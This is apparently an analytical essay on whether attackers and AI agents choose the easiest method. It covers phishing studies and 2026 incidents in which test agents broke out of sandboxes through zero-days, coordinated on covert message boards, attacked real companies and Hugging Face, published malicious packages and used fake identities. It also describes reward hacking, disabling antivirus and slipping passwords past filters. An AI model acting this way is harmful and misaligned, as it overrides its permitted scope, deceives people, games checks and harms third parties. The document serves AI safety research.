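This fits least effort well. When the block closed off one easy method, many attackers switched to the next easiest, and none of the replacements that Proofpoint describes depended on finding a new software flaw. Judging attackers too soon after a failure can also be misleading. Someone who had watched these groups only in the first few weeks after the block might have concluded that they only knew how to use macros.

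The figures are much weaker evidence about attackers who chose other victims or gave up. Proofpoint counted campaigns by the type of file they used, so a group would drop out of the macro count whether it stopped attacking or switched to people who don't use Office. Readers also can't tell from the percentages whether the total number of campaigns fell, because the 66% drop and the 175% rise start from different bases.

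In a few cases, researchers can follow a single group. TA542, the group behind the malware Emotet, sent so many documents with old-style Excel macros in March 2022 that it caused a spike in Proofpoint's data. Its activity dropped in April, and it then also began using Excel add-ins and shortcuts in zip files. This group adapted, but large, well-known groups are the easiest to follow and perhaps also the most likely to survive such a change.

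In theory, an attacker should escalate to a slightly harder method if it is still profitable, move on if there are easier victims elsewhere, and stop if neither option is profitable. Blocking macros was a mild test of these choices because attackers had an easy workaround. A defence without one would probably have led more attackers to switch victims or stop.

### Attackers who want one particular target

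All this evidence concerns criminals who will take any victim. A spy who wants the files of one ministry can't switch to an easier one. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such attackers out of their model. They mention work in game theory suggesting that even against a single target, it may be best to renew an attack only at regular intervals, but that result also comes from a model, not from observing spies.

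Some criminals do adapt quickly. According to the 2021 paper, attacks on chip-and-PIN bank cards require physical access, and the people who carry them out update their small set of exploits quickly.

In January 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave a talk called *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016) at a security conference. The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) reports that he said states' use of zero-days was "not that common". For large company networks, he said, many other ways in were "easier, less risky, and more productive".

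Joyce listed malicious email attachments, infected websites, USB sticks and known flaws that nobody had fixed as ways into a network. His teams often found administrators' passwords written into scripts. When the NSA returned to a network two years after testing it and reporting its weaknesses, many were still there.

Joyce said his hackers put in the time, probing a network and waiting, over and over, until an opening appeared. An investigator who looked only at the final step, perhaps a login with a password found in a script, would miss most of the work.

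This testimony deserves some caution because the head of a spying unit has reasons to play down its best tools. Fortune (2016) pointed out that Joyce did not mention one of them, a technique for slipping forged code into ordinary internet traffic. The testimony is also old, and SecurityWeek later reported a noticeable surge in the use of zero-days. That surge could still fit least effort if better defences had closed the easier routes, but Joyce's account may no longer describe how states usually get in.

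Evidence also comes from the victims' side. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, spent four years studying suspicious emails sent to ten human rights and news organisations, most of which worked on China or Tibet. In *Targeted Threat Index*, Hardy, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2014) rated how carefully the sender had tailored each message to its reader, from 0 to 5, and how well the attached malware hid itself on a computer, from 1 to 2. The index is the product of the two scores, with a maximum of 10.

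The senders put much more work into the messages than into the malware. More than half of the messages to each of the three most heavily targeted Tibetan groups scored at least 3 for tailoring, meaning they named a real sender and covered a topic relevant to the group. In one email to a group working on China, the sender posed as the group's funder and mentioned a planned meeting that was not public. Most of the malware scored 1 or 1.25, and none scored above 1.5.

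Careful messages could make simple malware more dangerous than advanced malware. An attack on activists in Bahrain used FinFisher, a sophisticated commercial spying program with the top technical score of 2. But the email that carried it was clumsy and scored only 2 for tailoring, which gave the attack a total of 4. The most threatening attacks in the study used much simpler malware and scored 6.25.

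Hardy and colleagues thought most of the attackers could develop their own malware, and some improved it over the four years. That suggests they had more skill than they used, but it doesn't show how much more. A group that knew Tibetan politics well but had only modest technical skill could have sent the same emails.

The study could make the attackers look cruder than they were, for two reasons. Staff passed on the emails they found suspicious, so the most convincing ones may never have reached the researchers. The technical score also covers the malware but not the exploit that installs it, so using a zero-day would not have raised the score.

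Help Net Security's *A look at advanced targeted attacks* describes malicious documents sent to the World Uyghur Congress, a human rights organisation. The attacks resembled other recent targeted attacks and did not use zero-days. Standard antivirus software still missed many of the files months or years later, so the senders had little need for better attacks.

This partly answers the objection. Attackers with a particular target also seem to avoid demanding technical work when they can, but they put far more time into research and waiting than mass attackers can. The general idea of least effort therefore still holds, but the numbers from the mass-attacker studies, such as the 800 days, don't apply to targeted attacks. The evidence is also much thinner than for mass attackers, consisting of one official's talk and the emails of a few organisations with small budgets.

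Both kinds of attacker have counterparts among AI agents. The Anthropic model that scanned roughly 9,000 systems was choosing among victims, like a mass attacker. An agent that has to get a file from one particular server is more like Joyce's hackers. If it is patient, its methods may look simple even when they took a lot of work.

### What stealth costs

Hiding an attack takes effort too. Hardy and colleagues note that advanced malware, which in their index means malware that hides itself well, takes much more time and effort, or money, to adapt to a target. An attacker has reason to spend those extra resources only if being caught would be a greater loss.

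Suppose, again with invented figures, that a noisy method takes 1 unit of effort and defenders catch it 30% of the time, while a stealthy method takes 5 units and they catch it 10% of the time. Stealth then takes 4 extra units and lowers the chance of being caught by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if being caught is as bad for the attacker as losing more than 4 / 0.2 = 20 units of effort.

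The noisy method is clearly better for a criminal who would lose one rented server, worth perhaps 5 units. A spy agency that would lose years of access, worth perhaps 100 units, should choose the stealthy one. The two attackers could be equally skilled, so a noisy attack may show only that the attacker had little to lose.

Some concealment is inexpensive. Even mass attackers disguise their files, because software does it for them. According to Allodi and colleagues, they also prefer flaws that they can exploit without any action by the victim, partly to avoid detection. But Herley points out that an attack on millions of people is bound to attract attention, so spending more to hide it would achieve little.

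The work-averse model also assumes that attackers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. A risk-averse attacker would choose stealth even if the loss from being caught were somewhat less than 20 units in the example, to avoid the chance of a large loss. A risk-seeking attacker might forgo it even if that loss were a little more than 20.

A simple attack can also be stealthy, as when an attacker logs in with a stolen password. Joyce said the easy routes are also less risky, so a cautious and very capable attacker may choose a crude method because it is harder to detect.

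## Whether AI agents also choose the easiest method

The attackers in the work-averse model put off building new exploits because the work takes time and money. An AI agent doesn't get bored or tired, and somebody else pays for its computing, so the model may not apply to it. An agent could still favour easy methods for other reasons, mostly to do with how developers train and run it.

### Reasons to expect easy methods first

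Most agents run under a limit on time or on tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes. A method with fewer steps is more likely to finish within the limit. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs, and allowed 15 minutes for each task. The honest solution to one task took about eight tool calls (single uses of a tool such as a command line). OpenAI's o3 instead found a file containing the answers and copied them, using two calls. In another run, a model wrote in its reasoning that tampering with a speed measurement was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

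When Thaman made tasks harder but left the same shortcuts open, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23. The share of runs with shortcuts rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. This fits the idea that agents choose the easiest method, but the harder versions also had tighter limits, misleading files and extra hidden checks. The models may have taken shortcuts more often because honest work was more likely to fail, rather than because it took longer.

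Familiarity probably matters too. Far more people have written about default passwords than about any one obscure flaw, so a model trained on their text is likely to come up with default passwords first. Older software also started with obvious methods. According to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, a prototype agent from the security firm Horizon3.ai found a sound card's administration page on its developer's home network in 2019, searched the web for the default login and got in.

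The way developers train agents is another reason to expect them to choose the easiest method. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to a high score. If the score depends only on the result, a shortcut can score as well as honest work. Training can only strengthen behavior the model has already tried, so the model should learn simple shortcuts, which it stumbles on more often, before complicated ones.

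*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the answers to maths problems in the prompt. The model learned to exploit a plainly stated answer within a few training steps. It took longer to learn when it had to do a short calculation to recover the answer, and each step added to the calculation slowed it further. But the model ended up with nearly full marks in every version, so making the shortcut more complex only delayed its use.

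*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that two small models started to cheat at about the time their honest performance stopped improving, and two others started when theirs fell. However, the cheating may have caused that fall.

### Reasons to doubt it

Unlike a person, an agent gives up nothing by spending a night looking for a flaw, and it has little reason to stop early unless its training penalised long runs. *CTFExplorer* (2026) tested agents that could start further agents to help them with web-based capture-the-flag exercises. They needed only one or two agents for the parts they solved, and used more where they were stuck. The extra agents often repeated what earlier ones had tried, so the added effort didn't amount to escalation.

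Training can also reward persistence. An agent that gives up on a hard task scores nothing, while one that tries twenty approaches may succeed with the last. Evan Peña of the security firm Armadin described its agent to Axios as "relentless". In a basic capture-the-flag exercise, an agent had tried to break out of the machine hosting it, reasoning that the flag might be on the system behind that machine.

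New exploits are also getting cheaper. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that building and testing an exploit costs about the same however many people use the software, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. AI agents lower that cost enough to make small, poorly maintained systems worth attacking. In the work-averse model, cheaper exploits shorten the wait for new ones, which might make attacks look more advanced. Cheaper exploits could also bring many more crude attacks, because the flaws in neglected systems are often unsophisticated.

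What is easy for an agent may be hard for a person. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that computers have separated skill from ability, because people can now use tools to do things they could never do themselves. A language model, for example, can read a program's entire source code much faster than a person can. An agent that always chose the method easiest for it might therefore look sophisticated to a human investigator.

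### Irregular's simulated company

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) tested what agents do when a security measure gets in the way of an everyday task. The firm built a network for a fictional company, with working servers and applications, and ran agents based on publicly available models from leading AI companies. The agents' instructions did not mention security or hacking.

| Task | Obstacle | What agents did in some runs |
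|---|---|---|
| Look up a fact in the company's wiki | Only administrators could open the page | Found a secret key in the wiki's source code and forged an administrator's login |
| Download a file to a backup server | Antivirus software blocked the file, which was malware | Found an administrator's password in a script and used it to turn off the antivirus software |
| Write a social media post based on a technical document | A filter blocked the post because it contained a password | Disguised the password so that the filter let it through |

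The instructions did push the agents hard to finish. In the wiki task, a lead agent supervising an analyst agent was told not to take no for an answer. The backup agent was told not to accept errors "for any reason". Irregular says developers often write such lines to improve performance. In the backup and social media tasks, the user was also an attacker, who asked for the malware or the password but not for a way around the defences.

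Irregular gives no exact rates. In its summary, it reports offensive actions in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but according to the full report, the backup agent was very likely to refuse once the antivirus software had blocked the file, and the agents writing the post refused in most runs. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary agents can turn to attacks, but weak evidence about how often they will.

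The backup task is the clearest case of an agent trying a harder method after an easier one failed. The agent first used the download tool its developers had provided. When that didn't work, it tried to turn off the antivirus software directly but lacked permission. It then looked through the scripts in its tool folder and found the password. Even this last step was crude, since Joyce's teams at the NSA had often found passwords in scripts too.

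In the wiki task, the analyst agent first tried to open the page with its own login and reported that it had no access. It looked for a flaw only after the lead agent rejected this and ordered it to use "EVERY trick, EVERY exploit, EVERY vulnerability". In the transcript that Irregular published, the analyst turned to the source code without first trying an easier attack, such as guessing the administrator's password. The page that denied it access had mentioned a list of known vulnerabilities stored with the code, so the code may have seemed the obvious place to look.

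The agents writing the post used methods that ranged from relabelling the password to hiding it in invisible characters. Irregular calls the invisible characters the most sophisticated method and saw them only rarely. The agents tried several ideas before one worked, but Irregular does not give the order, so they may not have moved steadily from simple to complex.

In all three tasks, reporting that the task was impossible would have taken the least work, so a general tendency to save effort can't explain why some agents carried on. At most, it describes how those agents then chose a method.

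### What happens when a shortcut closes

Reward hacking provides better evidence about the order in which agents try methods, because researchers can close a shortcut and run the same task again. The shortcuts found during ordinary training are often simple. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models mostly copied solutions that the designers had accidentally left in the environment, for instance in a project's version history. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes similar leaks in several public training environments. Its developers had checked their environments beforehand but still made 305 fixes during a single training run, though some of these repaired broken tasks rather than leaks.

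Models might have found more exploits during training if they had searched harder. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a dedicated agent searched the training environments for exploits and found many that the developers had not seen during training. The exploits that came up in training were therefore a poor guide to what a determined agent could find. But the dedicated agent was told to search and may have been a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching harder.

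Agents told to cheat try another method when one is blocked. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one agent look for ways to pass a test without doing the work. A second agent repaired the test, and a third checked that honest solutions still passed. Many tasks had several exploits, so each repair pushed the first agent towards a new one. In one case, agents found three ways to fake a working display.

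Persistent agents did not always find a way to cheat. One of the more complex exploits made the agent's program look fast by slowing down the program it was compared against. No agent found this exploit in 49 attempts without access to the test's code, but agents that could read the code used it twice. After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate at cheating on one set of tasks fell from 61% to 0%, even though it was told to cheat.

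Agents without such orders often go back to honest work if they can. When Thaman closed many shortcuts in the benchmark, for example by restricting access to files, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8%, compared with 83.2%), so most of them probably solved the tasks honestly instead of finding subtler shortcuts. The true share of runs with an exploit may be somewhat higher, because the detection software could miss new kinds of exploits.

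*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks with tests that no correct program could pass, so models could pass only by cheating. Some edited the tests, although they had been told not to. Others wrote programs that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it. The methods varied widely, but a model that used an elaborate one had not necessarily tried a simple one first.

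The best evidence of a sequence comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a model to do well under simulated regulations, including 32 sets based on real ones from which they had removed later amendments. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a rule against it and gave no reward to strategies that broke the rule, and the model moved on to subtler loopholes. It also tended to find the real loopholes in the order in which the authorities had closed them, perhaps because both people and models find the most obvious ones first. But the model may have read about the amendments in earlier training, and it had to move on because old loopholes no longer earned a reward.

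An agent may use one method first without preferring it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models often played several games honestly before they discovered a way to cheat. Once they had cheated, they almost always did so again. They played honestly at first because they didn't yet know they could cheat.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

When people direct an agent, they partly choose its methods. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. This was malicious use, so Claude was not a misbehaving agent in the sense used here. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, but the operators chose the targets, told Claude it was doing defensive security testing, and approved the main steps, such as moving from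 scouting to attack.

The campaign relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, but Claude also wrote attack code tailored to flaws it found.

Some security researchers were sceptical of the report, partly because defenders should find open-source tools easier to detect than custom malware. Lawfare replied that such tools were to be expected and that the innovation was the system around the model. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* likewise notes that the operators put their effort into connecting the tools to Claude. It adds that each request, taken alone, looked like routine security work. Ordinary tools fit that appearance, so the operators had reason to use them even if Claude could have managed something more advanced.

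The idea of least effort fits the human operators in this case better than it fits Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have logins that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The ordinary tools therefore probably reflect a mix of the operators' preferences, Claude's limits and weak defences.

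### Agents that do more than the task needs

Looking up the answer is an easy way to solve a hacking exercise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) lists it among the common ways models broke the rules. All five models in the analysis cheated at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more.

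But some of the cheating took a lot of work. When a configuration error made one exercise impossible to solve, the model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

Later that month, agents went much further in a hacking exercise with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise, and in 10 of them agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created several fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, which would explain some of the extra effort. But in others the agent left the exercise even though it had the instructions it needed to solve it as intended. Claude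 Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions that AISI identified, so these incidents may reflect that model more than agents in general.

The premise that agents are lazy is therefore too strong. The evidence better fits a weaker premise, that agents often try easy methods first and some go on to do far more than the task needs, as OpenAI's agents also did when they escaped from their test environment.

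Persistence matters most at well-defended targets. In the earlier worked example, a highly capable agent stuck to crude means there 20% of the time. If a persistent agent did so only 5% of the time, seeing an agent stick to crude means would lower the chance that it was highly capable to about 2% rather than 8%. Failing to escalate would then be stronger evidence of limited capability than it is for a criminal who wants to save effort. But many of Irregular's agents stopped because they refused to go on, and a refusal doesn't show that the agent couldn't have succeeded.

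## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents, compared by the defences they met

Between April and July 2026, AI agents under test attacked some real systems that almost anyone could have entered and others that could be entered only through previously unknown flaws. If agents fit their methods to the defences, they should use simple methods on weak targets and advanced ones on strong targets, and they mostly did. But in the largest incident, agents also ignored an easy answer they already had and did much harder work instead.

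### Anthropic's three incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Staff began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic dates the earliest to April, so it went unnoticed for about three months.

The break-ins came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six hit the same organisation. The rate is a poor guide to how likely agents are to attack when they can, because it is unclear how many of the other runs had a working internet connection, which an agent needs to reach a real company.

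Irregular supplied the test environments for all six runs, and they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Anthropic's prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access, called the environment a simulation, and set no limit on where the model could look for the flag. The models had been through their usual safety training, but they ran without the usual monitoring and without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in the public versions.

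In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It collected credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. In two runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

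The internal research model that scanned roughly 9,000 systems had also failed to reach its assigned target. The company it broke into had left a debugging page containing credentials open to the internet. Later in the run, the model noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

A model that tries thousands of systems and gets into one has in effect selected a target with weak defences, so its method was almost certain to look crude. The break-in is therefore even weaker evidence about the limits of the model's abilities than a break-in at an assigned target would be.

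Claude Mythos 5's attack is harder to rank by sophistication. Inside its fictional environment, the model found instructions telling new employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. If it published a malicious package under that name, the fictional company's computers would presumably install it.

The model needed an account to publish anything. The account required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, but they all failed. Then it found an email provider that let it register. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One was the security company's scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's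 systems.

None of these steps required a new software flaw, so Anthropic's description of the techniques as basic is fair as far as novelty goes, but the run still took planning and a good deal of persistence. Mythos 5 did not know the security company existed when it uploaded the package, so it can't have chosen a method to suit that company's defences.

### Other models in the same test environment

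Like Claude models, an OpenAI model found an open connection at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which the model had to attack a fictional target whose name, again, matched a real domain. This model, too, had been told that it had no internet access. It mistook the real website for part of the simulation, got in through what appeared to be a basic flaw, and found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular reported the incident to OpenAI on 29 July.

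Meta's case is similar, but few details are available. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a company statement from early August. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular for giving one of its models internet access, after which the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Meta promised a fuller report once it had finished investigating. It did not say how hard the vulnerability was to find, so the case is not evidence for or against least effort.

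OpenAI's incident in Irregular's test is useful because the model exploited a basic flaw in a website, while OpenAI models had used zero-days to attack Hugging Face in the same month. The comparison would be much stronger if the same model had done both, but OpenAI does not name the model in Irregular's test. The incidents at Irregular also don't independently confirm one another, since they share a supplier, a misconfiguration and perhaps some of the exercises.

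### How OpenAI's agents got out

The agents that reached Hugging Face started under much tighter restrictions. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a program that stores packages and fetches new ones from the internet.

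OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble back to 8 May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. They didn't need to hack anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them all a shared Artifactory login.

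On 13 May, an agent in a run that had internet access used a Hugging Face access key that someone had left publicly accessible. By 26 May, other agents had found a flaw that made Artifactory forward their requests to the internet. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test found a previously unknown flaw that gave the ordinary shared login administrator rights. They used Artifactory so heavily over the following week that it stopped working on 4 July.

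OpenAI took the damaged system offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the flawed routes. The tests resumed on 7 July. Of everything in these incidents, this period comes closest to testing how agents respond when somebody closes a route. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed. Within about a day of the restart, agents were online again, and that evening they had a new message board, with messages written into folder names.

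The switch resembles what criminals did when Microsoft blocked macros, except that it happened in a day or two and the new route to the internet was another zero-day. It shows that these agents could replace one unknown flaw with another, but not that they escalated, because there is no measure of whether the second flaw was harder to find than the first. The main model involved was also partly trained while the old message board and internet route existed, so it may have learned to look for openings in Artifactory in particular.

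### From public keys to Hugging Face's servers

Once online, the agents began by using what other people had left exposed. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working access keys in a public dataset on Hugging Face and posted them to the message board. The keys opened ordinary user accounts, which let the agents upload files but not control the platform's computers.

For that, the agents needed flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Early on 11 July, one agent uploaded a dataset built to make the server processing it return some of its secret data, including credentials. That afternoon, another agent got a server to run its commands. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, or groups of connected computers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the platform's dataset servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July, they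 used another zero-day to take control of the rebuilt Artifactory.

Inside Hugging Face, the agents moved from easy methods to hard ones. They used public keys first and turned to new flaws only when the keys no longer sufficed, which fits escalation well. But the order in the incident as a whole was different, because the agents in the test had to find a way out through Artifactory before they could use anybody's keys. Each barrier requires a different level of sophistication, and an agent has to deal with the barriers in the order it meets them.

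A later episode is somewhat better evidence for least effort. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI test noticed that the computer they were running on used a version of Linux with a recently published flaw. They downloaded the public exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine. Agents in these tests had already found several zero-days, but these agents used a known flaw where one was available.

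### How many agents took part

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most of the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

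OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined. Those that did had usually received a task they could not complete. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the longer they were allowed to work.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

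With so many agents, one can find a method that nearly all the others would miss. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of finding a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents finds it is about 70%, and if they share a message board, all of them can use it. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

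So the zero-days set a lower bound on what the group could do, and a less certain one on what any individual agent could do. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent got a Hugging Face server to run commands by reproducing an exploit that another agent had developed, which takes less skill than developing it. Someone who had only that agent's log might overestimate its ability to find flaws, whereas crude break-ins can lead people to underestimate an agent's ability.

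### An answer the agents did not trust

The agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one of them suggested that the test generated its flags by a predictable formula, which would let an agent calculate the flag for any task. Another agent later extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched the formula.

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was correct, but the agents thought it would also check how they had obtained the flag and would reject a calculated one. They therefore kept looking for a way to get their answers accepted, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, also describe the agents as trying to avoid a check that did not exist. OpenAI (2026) had at first reported that the agents were after the test's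 solutions.

If agents are expected to use the easiest method that would actually work, this case is a clear exception. They could have calculated the flag and submitted it, but hundreds of them instead spent days on an attack that could not raise their scores. Anyone who inferred from their methods that the grader was hard to satisfy would have been badly wrong.

It looks different when judged by what the agents expected to work. They did not expect the calculated flag to succeed, and they had some reason for that. They had been told to use only one particular flaw and warned that they would fail if they used anything else, and they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym. They could not easily test their belief, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer.

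I think the second reading is better for the first day or so, when agents were still choosing how to pass the test.

It explains the attack on Hugging Face less well. Many of the agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The first agent to run commands on a Hugging Face server reasoned that old logs there might contain something new, that it had a large budget left, and that it could help the others.

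Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It classified 97 as interested in the grader, 44 as exploring opportunistically and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest.

An attacker trying to save effort would be unlikely to behave like this. In the *G/c* model described earlier, effort has a limit because the attacker gives up something for each unit of it. An agent with days of computing time that it can't save for later gives up almost nothing, so the limit almost disappears. It may still try the easy approach first, but it has little reason to stop there.

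The evidence for these conclusions is uneven. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading, and they warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They did not have time to check the count of motives in detail. The point about the grader is more secure because it concerns how OpenAI ran the test, not what the agents were thinking.

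### When OpenAI noticed

Staff saw several early signs. An internal team noticed agents using the message board and the internet around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After the crash in July, responders found that somebody had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

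Hugging Face was quicker. It locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after they first got into its servers, and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. It didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after a new alert the day before.

### Agents that worked on people

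The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on two simulated networks between 25 and 28 July. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access for downloading tools, so they had nothing to escape from. It also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public project. It had found the project on the code-sharing site GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. Willison (2026) summarises the sequence from AISI's technical paper. The agent used a second account to endorse its change as if another person had reviewed it, and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used the second account to support the denial. The effort lasted about a day and a half.

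The defence was a person who reads proposed changes before accepting them, and the agent targeted that person rather than a software flaw. Phishing and fake endorsements are old tricks, so the method had little novelty, though writing plausible messages as several different people takes some skill.

The attempt also failed, so it is one of the few 2026 incidents that provide some evidence of what an agent could not do. Mythos 5 had time and all the internet access it needed, and it kept trying after people had become suspicious, but it couldn't persuade the maintainer. However, this was only one maintainer, and AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

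GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two unauthorised actions, both in a single run. OpenAI says the model picked up a GitHub access key that another developer's agent had left in public, and set up a server with attack code for a known flaw, but the code didn't work. Two weeks earlier, agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, although they depended on other agents' discoveries. The AISI case alone gives no sign that the model had been involved in that attack.

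All of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with unauthorised behaviour must have been Mythos 5's. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of Sol's 35 (3%). The difference is large, but the runs were not fully independent, because some agents left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Mythos 5 used much the same approach in two settings with different defences, which is a problem for the idea that defences determine the method. It published a malicious package in Irregular's environment and tried to add malicious code to a public project in AISI's. Both are supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim will later install. This may have been the promising route that took the least effort both times. Or the model may tend to turn to supply-chain attacks early, in which case its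 methods reflect a habit at least as much as the defences it met.

AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour.

### A case from ordinary use

All these incidents come from security tests, mostly with some safeguards off. Lu and Bengio add one from everyday life, based on reports by ABC News in Australia. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent, which ran on Claude, whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the waiting list. The man immediately told it to undo the change, but the agent couldn't.

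This break-in required almost no sophistication, and the agent used almost none. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, so the case at least shows that crude misbehaviour can occur without a test that invites an attack.

### The incidents side by side

| Case | Defence met | Method used | Agent's belief about its setting | Safeguards | How and when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | Open connection, weakly defended company | Basic techniques | Simulation at first, later a real company | Classifiers and monitoring off, safety training on | Anthropic's review, 24 July |
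| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Open connection, scanner that ran the package | Malicious package | Simulation, after some doubt | Same | Same |
| Anthropic: research model | Open connection, exposed debugging page | Credentials from the page, SQL injection | Simulation, then real, and it stopped | Same | Same |
| OpenAI: test at Irregular | Open connection, website with a basic flaw | The basic flaw, then credentials | Simulation | Reduced | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
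| OpenAI: Hugging Face | No direct internet access, then a large platform's servers | Public access keys and several zero-days | Often aware that the target was out of scope | Deployment safeguards off | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July |
| AISI: Mythos 5 | Internet open by design, human reviewer | Malicious code, fake identities, emails | Unclear | Classifiers off | Security monitoring, 28 July |
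| Ortutay: Meta model | Open connection, flaw of unknown difficulty | Exploited the flaw | Not reported | Not reported | Disclosed in early August |
| Lu and Bengio: gym booking | No check on who cancels | Cancelled another person's place | Real task | Ordinary use | The user, at once |

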